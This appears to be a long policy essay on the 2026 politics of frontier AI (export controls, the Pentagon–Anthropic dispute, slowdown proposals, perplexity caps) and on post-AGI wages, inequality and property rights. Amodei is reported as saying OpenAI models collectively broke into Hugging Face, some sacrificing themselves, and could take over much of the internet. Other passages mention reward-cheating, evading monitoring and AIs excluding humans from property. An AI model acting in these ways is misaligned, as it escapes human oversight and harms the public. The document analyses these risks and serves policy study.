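The Trump administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, so the public does not know which models it covers or who may read it. Conner (2026), in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, calls the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

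On the other side, Just Security points out that the executive order describes its main provisions as voluntary, and argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory scheme with no basis in statute. Both sides can be right, since a request may be optional in law and very hard to refuse in practice. Export controls do have a statutory basis, and Anthropic needed an actual licence for nearly three weeks in June, until Lutnick's letter ended the controls. A company that has watched this happen will probably treat the next voluntary request as an instruction.

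The system still lacks most of the protections that make ordinary licensing tolerable. A drug company knows which trials a regulator expects, receives reasons for a refusal and can appeal. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the AI system "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks quoted by PYMNTS. The Atlantic Council adds that export controls normally target a particular use, such as developing a weapon, and are poorly suited to shutting down a whole service. It recommends that the government produce a written finding of broad, continuing harm before suspending a model, send it to congressional committees within 48 hours, and let the order lapse after 30 days unless new evidence supports it. Under those rules, the June order would have met the 30-day limit, but the Commerce Department would have had to set out its evidence.

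Congress could settle the legal question. In early December, it had three major proposals pending that would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted to prohibit the use of its models for fully automated killing and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes", which would leave the limits to the law and to military commanders.

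In March, after tense talks, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a term it usually reserves for companies linked to foreign adversaries. The label could limit federal agencies' use of Claude. Anthropic sued, and the case was still open in July. Mondaq reports that the government also proposed contract terms that would give it the same freedom with every AI tool it buys.

Each side has a serious argument. Voters can remove the politicians who direct an army, but nobody elected Anthropic's founders to decide how the country fights. Anthropic could answer that existing law was written on the assumption that surveillance takes a lot of staff. Officials might lawfully collect scattered records about millions of people but lack the staff to read them, and a capable model removes that obstacle before legislators have considered the change.

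The government objected in March that Anthropic restricted its models too much and in June that it restricted them too little. These demands are inconsistent if the government's aim was caution, but not if it wanted to set the restrictions itself. However, they came from different departments, and the Commerce Department maintained a testing agreement with Anthropic throughout, so they may reflect poor coordination more than a plan.

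### Why restraint costs less when rivals share it

Suppose two companies each have a new model ready and an older one on sale. Each can release the new one now or spend three months making it safer. Customers will spend $10 billion in that time if either company sells its new model, and $9 billion if neither does. Companies with equally good models split the market equally, but if only one sells a new model, it takes $8 billion and its rival gets $2 billion. Releasing now also costs $1 billion in hurriedly rented chips. The table shows each company's revenue minus that cost.

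| | B releases now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A releases now | A $4 billion, B $4 billion | A $7 billion, B $2 billion |
| A waits | A $2 billion, B $7 billion | A $4.5 billion, B $4.5 billion |

A earns more by releasing its system whether or not B does. B faces the same choice, so both release and earn $4 billion each. If they could rely on each other to wait, each would earn $4.5 billion without losing customers to the other.

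The companies could not rely on trust alone to keep an agreement, because either could gain $2.5 billion by breaking it. Someone would have to monitor both companies, and cheating would have to cost more than it earned. Even with enforcement, the companies might not want an agreement. If new models enlarged the market to $14 billion, each would make $6 billion by releasing now and would wait only if it cared about the harm to other people or a law required it.

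Developers outside the agreement could also undercut it. Freely downloadable models trail the leading ones by four months. If a pause lasted much longer than that, customers would switch to those models, unless their makers depend on the leaders' progress and slow down too.

Competition law is another obstacle. Rivals who agree to delay better products look like a cartel, and customers in the table do pay almost as much for older models. An article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty over antitrust law discourages developers from co-operating on safety, and that lawmakers could protect those who do.

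### What the companies have done

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI's Altman and Brockman published on 30 November, says the pause came at "a real competitive cost". Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Both companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside them, but thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says the evaluators have less than the employee-like access the companies promised.

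Both companies gave something up by taking these steps, but they went on releasing stronger models during the autumn. Amodei has said that an extra year or two for safety research would greatly reduce the danger, and six weeks is about a ninth of a year.

### What they have proposed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down in September. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face as a group, with some sacrificing themselves for the others' success. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so researchers could not have learned much about the dangers. He wrote that researchers can now see what goes wrong by studying today's models.

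Amodei's plan has three steps: evaluators inside every frontier developer, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an international agreement that includes China. The evaluators come first because they make it possible to check the other promises, which the payoff table does not account for. Amodei concedes that some co-ordination would need the government's help to be legal.

In November he went further and asked for legislation. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that he wants public agencies or licensed testers to be able to block a model's training or release, and developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. These limits would partly address Howard's complaint because they would apply to a company's own research as well as its sales.

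Altman and Brockman propose that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit as safeguards improve. They would track progress mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says OpenAI has now got below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gives to the correct next fragment has risen from about 37% to about 45% or more. Pachocki considers this a more lasting measure than benchmark tests, which soon become too easy for models.

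Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December that the measure would restrain the wrong models. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a trained model for doing tasks well. This can make a model far more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures he used for OpenAI's older models.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
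|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the number, and that limiting this stage of training would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. He would combine tests of the finished model, checks on whether it can evade monitoring, resident auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model internally.

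His figures are a strong objection to using perplexity alone, but OpenAI had proposed using it alongside other evaluations. The two companies differ more deeply over enforcement. OpenAI relies on an agreement among developers and does not say who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei wants a law, but Mowshowitz doubts that even a law would constrain companies much, because a company can meet a requirement to assess risks without taking the assessment seriously.

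Governments have shown little support for a slowdown. Alberto, who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected one because "whoever wins AI wins", while China dismissed Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook". The United States and China have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Trump also said in November that he and Xi Jinping saw a need for some joint guardrails, but he gave no details.

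### Capability, good business or state power

Concern about what models can do set off nearly all of these events. Nobody restricted the chatbots of 2023 in this way, and the Mythos limits, the June order and both companies' delays came only after models had become good at breaking into computers. This fits the capability argument, but capability has overridden profit only slightly so far. The delays have lasted only weeks, and Amodei says a co-ordinated slowdown would not sacrifice commercial advantage.

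Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that new technologies bend "toward money". He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown tends to preserve the leader's position, since a company with 70% of the customers would keep most of them while its rivals waited. Amodei also gives reasons why caution can benefit a company, saying in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that recruits often choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice and that rivals then take more interest in that practice.

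Musk's reaction is some evidence against this reading, since he supported Amodei even though his company, xAI, was behind the leaders and had the most to lose from a freeze. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that his support was three words, "Dario is right", which committed him to nothing. The Pentagon dispute is harder to explain as good business, since Anthropic could have quietly allowed both uses.

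The view that governments decide is the best explanation of what happened to products already on sale. Anthropic wanted to keep selling Fable 5 but stopped within hours because the Commerce Department told it to. The heads of several leading companies said they wanted a slowdown, but Trump's refusal left them without the legal help they needed to arrange one.

But governments face competitive pressure too. Lutnick said that restoring Fable 5 would strengthen America's leadership in AI, and Trump rejected a slowdown for the same reason that both companies in the payoff table release now. A government that fears a rival country may hold back a particular model for a few weeks but will be reluctant to slow the whole industry. It might also have little power over the owner of an AGI.

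### Whom state control would serve

The June order restricted access to AI by nationality. A company seeking profit won't provide a crop adviser to a Kenyan smallholder with $3 to spend, but under the order even a Kenyan with $3,000 could not have bought access to Fable 5. When access began to return, selected American organisations got it first. Mondaq describes the wider policy as the US government wanting unrestricted use of AI for itself, including in war, while limiting what people and businesses abroad can have.

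Foreigners could still benefit from such limits. If an order stops criminals from using a model to attack hospital software, patients are safer in every country that uses the software. That benefit depends on the danger being real. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, said the information Fable 5 could reveal was far more valuable to defenders than to attackers. If she is right, the order left many defenders worse protected. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the restrictions could also shift foreign sales to Chinese companies, whose models cannot be withdrawn once people have downloaded them.

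Officials can also use their control over AI systems for their own benefit. The James Madison Institute argues that any regulatory choke point will become a tool of political power for later administrations. Anthropic was suing the government when the June order arrived, which raises the suspicion that the order was a punishment. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later are evidence against this, since OpenAI had no such lawsuit, but the suspicion is hard to disprove because the framework is secret.

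Only American voters can replace these officials, but voters elsewhere would gain from rules that stopped Washington acting arbitrarily. The Atlantic Council proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that already tests frontier models, review their safety under public agreements. The Commerce Department could then restrict a model only on the basis of a written finding from the centre. In July the centre was short of money and had no confirmed director.

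## Whether ownership would still decide who benefits after AGI

Suppose AGI arrives, people keep control of it, and governments keep protecting property. Machines could then do any job, and somebody would own the machines. That might end the market order, because many things people now pay for would cost almost nothing. Or it might strengthen that order, because people who own nothing could no longer get ahead by working.

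### The simplest model

One line can describe such an economy:

Y = A(K + bL)

Y is output, K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers. A is what one machine produces in a year, and b is the number of machines that would produce as much as one worker. Competing employers pay workers what they add to output, so the wage is Ab. The labour share is bL/(K + bL).

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and 100 machines, and each worker or machine produces $40,000 a year. Total output is $8 million, and half of that pays wages. If the machines build more machines until there are 9,900, output rises 50-fold to $400 million. Each worker still earns $40,000, so labour's share of output falls from 50% to 1%.

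Machines still cost money, so the wage doesn't fall to zero. An employer who would have to pay $40,000 to rent a machine will pay a person the same. But new machines no longer need people to run them, so adding more doesn't raise the wage. Today a haulage company that buys another lorry has to find another driver, which pushes up drivers' pay. Buying a lorry that drives itself doesn't add to the demand for drivers.

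This result depends mainly on three assumptions. The first is that machines can do every job, including those customers might prefer a person to do. The second is that the last machine is as useful as the first, which would not be true if the economy ran short of land or energy. The third is that employers compete for workers, since a single employer could pay less than Ab. Under these assumptions, better machines alone would not change the wage. If each machine became ten times as productive and workers stayed the same, A would rise to $400,000 and b would fall to 0.1, leaving the wage at $40,000.

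The equation does not account for who owns the machines. If each of the 100 people owned 99 of them, everyone would receive $4 million a year, and a labour share of 1% would not be a concern. If one person owned them all, the other 99 would live on $40,000 each in an economy 50 times as rich as before. Under these assumptions, the market order would decide who benefits even more than before, because people's incomes would depend almost entirely on what they own.

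### How wages could fall before AGI arrives

The simple model starts when machines can already do everything. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how an economy gets there. Like Acemoglu and Restrepo, they treat work as a collection of tasks, which they rank by how much computing each takes to automate. As computing improves, machines can do more of the tasks. The tasks complement one another, so doing a lot more of one does little to make up for doing too little of another.

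The table applies their formula to an invented economy with nine machines per worker, where a worker who had to do everything unaided would produce $10,000 a year. It uses their figure of 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which means that tasks replace each other poorly.

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Machine owners' income per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
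| 0% | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $36,000 | $32,400 | $3,600 |
| 75% | $80,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 90% | $100,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| 100% | $100,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |

Automation raises wages at first, because machines take over part of the work and people concentrate on the rest. Wages peak when machines can do about 68% of the tasks, then fall because too many workers compete for too few tasks. At 90%, there is too little work that only people can do, so some of them have to compete directly with machines. Wages therefore reach their lowest point before AGI arrives.

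More machines could prevent this. With 36 per worker instead of nine, the wage at 90% automation would be about $94,700, because a huge amount of machinery would depend on the last human tasks. At 100% automation, the wage would still be $10,000. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, and they simulated four versions of it.

| Scenario | When machines can do everything | What happens to wages |
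|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Never | They rise with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | After 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | After 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Never, but many tasks go quickly | They collapse early and start to recover around year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios the economy ends up growing 18% a year, assuming a machine produces half its own cost every year. If it produced 30% of its cost, the same formula would give 8%. The direction of wages is more informative than these growth rates.

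Two of their extensions have opposite effects on wages. If society reserves enough jobs for people, perhaps those of priests and judges, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. But if production also needs something nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, wages do worse. Suppose such a resource earns 10% of all income in the 100-worker economy. Raising the number of machines from 100 to 9,900 then increases output about 34-fold instead of 50-fold, and the wage falls by about a third, while the owners of the resource gain.

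### Work the economy could do without

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches nearly the same equation from more general assumptions. Restrepo is Acemoglu's co-author and now sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing food and energy are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality, live performance and even academic economics may be supplementary.

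Restrepo shows that if computing power keeps growing, AI eventually works on every bottleneck task, perhaps alongside people, who may also keep some supplementary work to themselves. A person's wage can't exceed the cost of the computing needed to replace that person, so a violinist might still play to full houses while the economy grew a thousandfold, yet earn barely more per concert. Restrepo writes that after AGI "we would not be missed," whereas today the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working.

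The labour share might take a long time to collapse. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. Eight billion brains would then have at least 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would catch up in 16 to 23 years. The collapse would come much sooner if software could do a person's job with far less computing than a brain uses, as it already does in arithmetic and chess.

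How wages change also depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, companies automate the easiest tasks first and workers move gradually to the others. If the limit is know-how, a breakthrough can automate the last task that a group of workers was needed for, and their pay drops at once.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would end up at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. But he compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing at all. In the table above, the wage starts at $10,000, rises above $40,000 and ends at $10,000. This is consistent with the proof, although anyone working at the peak loses more than three-quarters of their pay. Workers in the zone would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo answers that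 AGI would help expand the supply of both and that wages and rents together would still rise, but people who rent their homes could still be worse off.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, call the benefit to workers "much less assured", partly because today's economy is already halfway along this path. They also question whether computing power will grow fast enough, since yearly gains in the speed of ordinary processors fell from 52% around 2000 to 4% by 2018. AI chips have kept improving for longer. Their most serious objection is that Restrepo assumes employers pay workers what they add, but the owners of AI companies might gain enough political power to change that rule.

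### Whether inequality would grow without limit

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Many economists objected that this process corrects itself. They reasoned that a worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as capital accumulates, its return falls and wages rise.

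In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that the critics were right about the past but that AGI would remove the correction. They expect robots to stay useful however many there are, so that nearly all income eventually goes to the people who own them. Share ownership is already concentrated. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. Housing makes up about half of what the poorer half own, and it plays no part in building robots.

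If everyone saved the same share of their income and earned the same return, inequality would stop rising at some high level. Rudolf Laine, a writer on AI, has argued that something like this would happen. According to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he reasons that AI will do all the work, including starting companies, and will give everyone equally good investment advice, so every fortune will grow at the same rate and people will keep their current wealth ranking.

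Trammell and Patel expect the gap to widen instead. Suppose one family has $1 million, earns 10% a year and reinvests all of it. Another has $100,000, earns 8% a year and spends a quarter of its earnings, so its savings grow by 6% a year. After 50 years the first family has about $117 million and the second about $1.8 million. The first family started with 10 times as much as the second and now has 64 times as much. The difference in returns is realistic because large investors can buy into private companies that ordinary savers can't. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

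They also expect poor countries to stop catching up. For decades these countries have grown quickly by importing machinery and putting their plentiful workers to better use. If machines no longer need workers, a country's income will depend mainly on how much capital it already has. Millions of people in East Asia escaped poverty by getting factory jobs, but a Kenyan smallholder's children could not then do the same.

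The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that the process would go this far. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that people must keep saving just to replace capital that wears out, and that investors will add more only if the return covers this loss and pays them about 3% for waiting. He puts the yearly loss at perhaps 30%, because AI hardware loses much of its value when the next year's arrives. For accumulation to continue forever, capital would have to keep earning about 33%, however much of it there already was. He thinks capital's share of income might stop rising at 70% or 80%.

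Obsolescence is a weaker obstacle than he suggests, because old chips lose value when new ones provide more computing for the same money. Suppose a unit of computing costs $100 and earns $20 a year, a return of 20%, below his 33%. If the price falls by a quarter each year, it will be about $56 after two years. The same $20 is then a return of 36%, and investment resumes. This works only if the unit still earns $20 when computing has become abundant, so the dispute still depends on how well machines replace people.

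Albrecht's argument is stronger when he points to land, energy and other limits, since shortages of these could stop capital from accumulating indefinitely. But in the version of Korinek and Suh's model with a fixed resource, wages still fall to the level of the return on machines even though accumulation stops. Even if capital took only 70% to 80% of income, labour's share, now around 60% in the United States, would fall by half or more.

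In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks why anyone should mind inequality, writing that he would happily accept freedom from ageing and a thousand times his present wealth while other people owned galaxies. If the common good means total welfare, he has a point. But he accepts one argument against inequality, that great wealth turns into political power. A person with a comfortable income in such an economy would depend on the richest owners continuing to allow it.

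### Whether property rights would survive

All of this assumes that the law would still decide who owns what. A share in an AI company is a claim that a court will enforce, and a court needs people or machines to carry out its orders. Mowshowitz collects several doubts that property law would keep working. Eliezer Yudkowsky compares relying on human property law in a world of superintelligence to waving a written claim of ownership at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, points out that property rights have often not survived much smaller upheavals.

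Yudkowsky's doubt is mainly about AI that nobody controls, but property rights could also fail while people remained in charge. *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad*, a post on LessWrong, argues that an AI that faithfully served only its maker could still concentrate power enormously. If one company's AGI ran the police and the land registry, other people's shares would be worth only what that company chose to honour. A reader replied that whoever was in charge would probably provide for everyone else, since doing so would cost almost nothing. That is plausible, but people would then depend on the generosity of whoever was in charge rather than on what they owned.

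Human owners might also lose out without anyone breaking the law. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge recalls how industrialists overtook the landed gentry without seizing their land. Factories were a new kind of capital with much higher returns, and the people who understood them got rich faster. He expects AI to create new kinds of capital too, and AI systems to understand them better than human investors do. Mowshowitz adds that AIs would find it hard to do business if the law didn't let them own property, but that if it did, they would be the best investors and end up with nearly everything.

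In the podcast interview AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Guive Assadi argues that giving AIs property would make people safer. He says AIs that owned property would not rob or kill people, because that would undermine a property system that was very valuable to them. An AI that helped take property from people who were no longer useful might also expect a newer model to do the same to it.

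The interview discusses Tasmania, an awkward case for Assadi's argument. British settlers took the Aboriginal people's land and killed many of them in the early nineteenth century, yet the settlers' own titles to land remained secure. The settlers excluded a group they did not recognise as owners, and AIs that could easily co-ordinate with one another might exclude people in the same way. Assadi's argument is stronger if AIs and people own things together through the same companies and banks, because there would then be no clean way to separate their property.

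### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five colleagues describe how people could lose influence over society without any AI rebelling or anyone planning it. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people make choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems need people to run. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it must keep them reasonably content. A company needs staff, who might refuse an order. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, each organisation has a reason to switch to it, and people lose the influence that came from being needed.

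When people lose influence in one area, their losses in others get worse. Companies that earn money without workers can spend it on lobbying for laws that suit them. AI systems that write most of the news and keep people company can shape what voters want. Voters might then approve each step, and elections would continue but decide less and less.

Trammell and Patel accept that workers would lose bargaining power but think democracy could survive. They suggest that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production, and that AI may spread destructive abilities widely. They hope societies could find new ways to spread power deliberately, much as people now get fit at the gym instead of through manual work.

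A comment under their essay, apparently by Kulveit, rejects this. An engineered virus would threaten people far more than it would threaten a state that ran on machines. And if ordinary people could hold the state to ransom, rulers would have a strong reason to watch them closely or reduce their numbers. The comment is convincing about violence, but it doesn't rule out other ways of spreading power, such as giving many separate groups control over parts of the computing supply.

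Another objection is that if everyone had a loyal AI adviser, it would warn them that they were losing control. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that a warning is not enough when those who act on it lose out to competitors. In the layoff trap, every firm foresaw the damage and automated anyway. Countries could face the same problem. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, yearly growth equals half the share of output that a country saves, minus 10 percentage points for capital wearing out. A country that saves 56% of its output grows by 18% a year. If a neighbour lets its citizens spend another 10% of output, it saves 46% and grows by 13%. If the two economies start at the same size, the first is about 2.4 times as large after 20 years. Forethought's *will automation cause runaway inequality*, an interview with Trammell, discusses whether autocracies could outgrow democracies after AGI.

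Treaties and alliances can relieve the pressure to keep up, as they have for decades in Luxembourg, which has much bigger neighbours. It is much harder to say whether similar alliances would last once armies no longer needed many people.

### The intelligence curse

Drago, the critic of Mechanize, makes a related argument with Laine in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They base it on the resource curse, in which some countries rich in oil or minerals have poor and badly governed populations. A ruler with oil income has less need for educated, productive citizens who pay tax. They think AGI would put every government and large company in that ruler's position. In their account, unlike Kulveit's, powerful people may keep full control and stop investing in everyone else.

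Suppose schools cost a government $20 billion a year and make workers productive enough to pay an extra $30 billion in tax. Even a ruler who doesn't care about children would keep the schools open. Now suppose machines earn nearly all the income. Taxes on AI companies bring in ten times what the government used to collect, but schooling adds only $1 billion a year to tax revenue. The same ruler would come out $19 billion a year ahead by closing the schools, even though the government could afford them more easily than before.

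Norway is the best-known counterexample to the resource curse. It was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it invests the proceeds in a publicly owned fund. Researchers also disagree about how general the curse is. Michael Ross has found that oil helps autocrats stay in power, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over a much longer period, found no such effect. If institutions make the difference, a country with good ones before AGI might keep them.

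Norway is a milder test than AGI would be, because most Norwegians kept their jobs and went on paying tax, so their government still needed them. Pensioners are a closer comparison. They no longer work, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote and because younger people expect to be old one day. This is good evidence that people can keep influence without being economically useful, but weaker evidence about a society in which nobody is useful, since pensioners now live alongside working people who staff the tax office and the police and who want their own parents looked after.

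### Competitive markets with AI agents

Even if people kept their property and their votes, AI agents might do much of their buying and selling. Two theorems in economics are about when markets work well. The first welfare theorem is that trade leads to a Pareto efficient outcome if everyone takes prices as given and everything that matters has a price. An outcome is Pareto efficient when nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. The second welfare theorem is that, under further conditions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade.

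Efficiency is a weak standard, because an outcome can be efficient even if one person owns all 9,900 machines and everyone else lives on $40,000. Any transfer would make the owner worse off. The first theorem is about waste and has little to do with fairness, which the second theorem addresses more directly.

The usual proof of the first welfare theorem treats every participant as either a person with wishes or a tool without any. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Elija Perrier (2026) of the University of Technology Sydney proves a version for economies that also contain AI systems acting on people's behalf or for themselves. This version holds if, among other things, agents pursue their users' interests or the cost of any departure from them is priced in, nobody manipulates other people's wishes without paying for it or facing regulation, and buyers can check what they are getting.

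He puts a limit on the harm a badly aligned agent can do on a given budget, if one can measure its errors in the same units as its user's welfare. Suppose an AI shopping agent never misjudges a product's value to its user by more than $20. It might overrate one laptop by $20 and underrate another by $20, and so buy a laptop worth up to $40 less to the user than the best choice. The loss can't exceed twice the largest error, so the limit is useful only if someone can find out how large the errors are.

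Manipulation is harder to fix because it changes the preferences economists use to judge the result. If a low-priced companion app makes its users eager to keep talking, their satisfaction is poor evidence that they are better off, even though each sale would look like a gain.

A market that would otherwise work can collapse when buyers can't check what they're buying. Suppose half the medical reports on sale are genuine and worth $100, and the other half are worthless AI forgeries. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay only $50, the average value. If a genuine report costs $60 to produce, honest sellers leave and only forgeries remain. George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, with used cars as his example. Perrier argues that AI makes forgery cheap while checking stays slow.

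He acknowledges that most of these failures are old, but he thinks AI will make them common enough that economists can no longer treat them as exceptions. If one of his theorem's conditions fails, the market may still be efficient, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

Perrier's companion paper on the second theorem considers AI systems that may have interests of their own. Redistribution needs a stable list of recipients, and an AI that could copy itself a thousand times might claim a thousand shares. Its preferences might also change with the setting, so that no single ranking explained all its choices and the government could not tell which allocation to aim for. Some losses, such as losing the right to decide for oneself, may have no price.

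Perrier takes no position on whether AI systems have welfare. If they don't, most of the problems with copying and shifting preferences disappear, because the government can leave AI systems out when it adds up welfare. Manipulation and checking would still be a problem for people. Transfers would also remain a problem, since a government would have to be able to tax the owners of AGI before it could redistribute anything.

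## What each view recommends for the common good

People's proposals depend on what they think drives AI. Those who blame profit want to change which uses are profitable, or to develop AI without the profit motive. Those who expect capability to become the deciding factor want to make sure people can control the systems, and to settle who those people are. Those who see profit and capability as parts of a single process want the public to have a claim on AI's earnings before those earnings become enormous. Proposals for sharing AI's benefits may work only if governments and companies adopt them early, because a government might be unable to tax the owners of an AGI once they no longer needed courts or police.

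### Taxes, research and workers' voice

Acemoglu and Johnson (2023), in *Rebalancing AI*, explain why higher productivity does not necessarily lead companies to hire more workers. Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 chairs a day, and new machines let 20 workers make the same number. Output per worker rises fivefold, but if the machines limit how many chairs can be made, a twenty-first worker would add nothing. Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to favour tools that make an extra worker worth hiring.

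They propose taxing spending on hiring and training people at the same marginal rate as spending on equipment and software. In the earlier example, taxes led an employer to choose software that cost $105 over a person who cost $100. With an 11% tax on both, the person would cost $111 and the software about $117, so the employer would keep the person. If the software cost $50 before tax, the employer would still choose it. Equal taxes prevent only the automation that is profitable because of the tax system.

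Preventing the layoff trap would require a larger tax. In that example, a tax of $30 per automated job would make each of the seven firms bear the full loss of sales it caused, so they would automate no more than if they decided together. A real government would have to guess the right figure, and companies could move the work abroad. In 2017, South Korea decided on a much milder measure, cutting tax credits for investment in automation. It still has more industrial robots per worker than any other country.

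Acemoglu and Johnson also want public money for tools that help people such as teachers and medical staff, and a team of AI specialists to advise government agencies. They would tax digital advertising and give people ownership of their data, which would weaken companies' incentive to keep users hooked. They would give workers a say in how companies develop AI, and legally restrict the use of poorly tested systems in hiring, firing and monitoring.

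Some workers already have such a say. German employers need the agreement of elected works councils before they install software that can monitor staff. Hollywood writers went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI. The writers won because the studios needed scripts. If AI could write scripts that audiences liked as much, a strike would cost the studios little, so this remedy is weakest when AI can replace workers, which is the outcome that worries them most.

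### Public AI and the post-growth programme

A government or charity could also provide AI that the market neglects. It could cover the $200 million loss that kept the developer in the earlier example from building the crop disease adviser, and it could adapt a downloadable model instead of training its own.

O'Neill and colleagues want to go much further and treat AI as a global commons, a resource that people govern together. Many overlapping authorities would regulate data, energy and computing, and the main AI laboratories would become collectively owned nonprofits. Because AI affects everyone, not only the staff of these companies, they also see a strong argument for nationalising its development or moving it to an international laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics.

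Public developers already exist on a small scale. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model trained on a public supercomputer with text from more than 1,000 languages, and published its weights, data and methods. Apertus did not match the best commercial models. The main obstacle to matching them is cost, which is on the scale of Anthropic's nearly $900 billion in commitments. A public developer that stayed a year behind could still serve schools and clinics well, but it would have little influence over the first AGI.

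Public ownership is part of what O'Neill and colleagues call a post-growth programme, in which rich countries would stop treating GDP growth as their goal. The economy would aim to meet several minimum needs at once without damaging the planet, rather than maximise any single measure. Governments would cap data centres' energy use, tax high incomes and wealth heavily, and shorten working hours. They would also favour AI tools for specific problems over agents that act on their own.

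For people who lose their jobs, O'Neill and colleagues prefer a job guarantee to a basic income, because they worry that money alone would leave people without a purpose. The guaranteed jobs would be in fields the market undervalues, such as mental health support and restoring the environment. From 2020, the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants had higher incomes, more structure to their days and more contact with other people. The scheme involved only about a hundred people, so it is weak evidence about a country where machines do most of the work.

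Competition is the main difficulty for the rest of the programme. If a country capped computing, its data centres would probably move elsewhere, and its companies would then rent AI from abroad. The caps would work much better under a treaty. O'Neill and colleagues also suggest that AGI might be able to do the calculations a planned economy needs, which critics have long said nobody can do. A planner would still need to know what people wanted, and people often learn what they want only by choosing.

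### Bargaining over data and paying for results

Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, argue that whoever has the most computing power then captures most of the value of information, and that other people lose the incentive to produce it. They want journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users to pool their data and appoint organisations to negotiate payment and what developers may use the data for.

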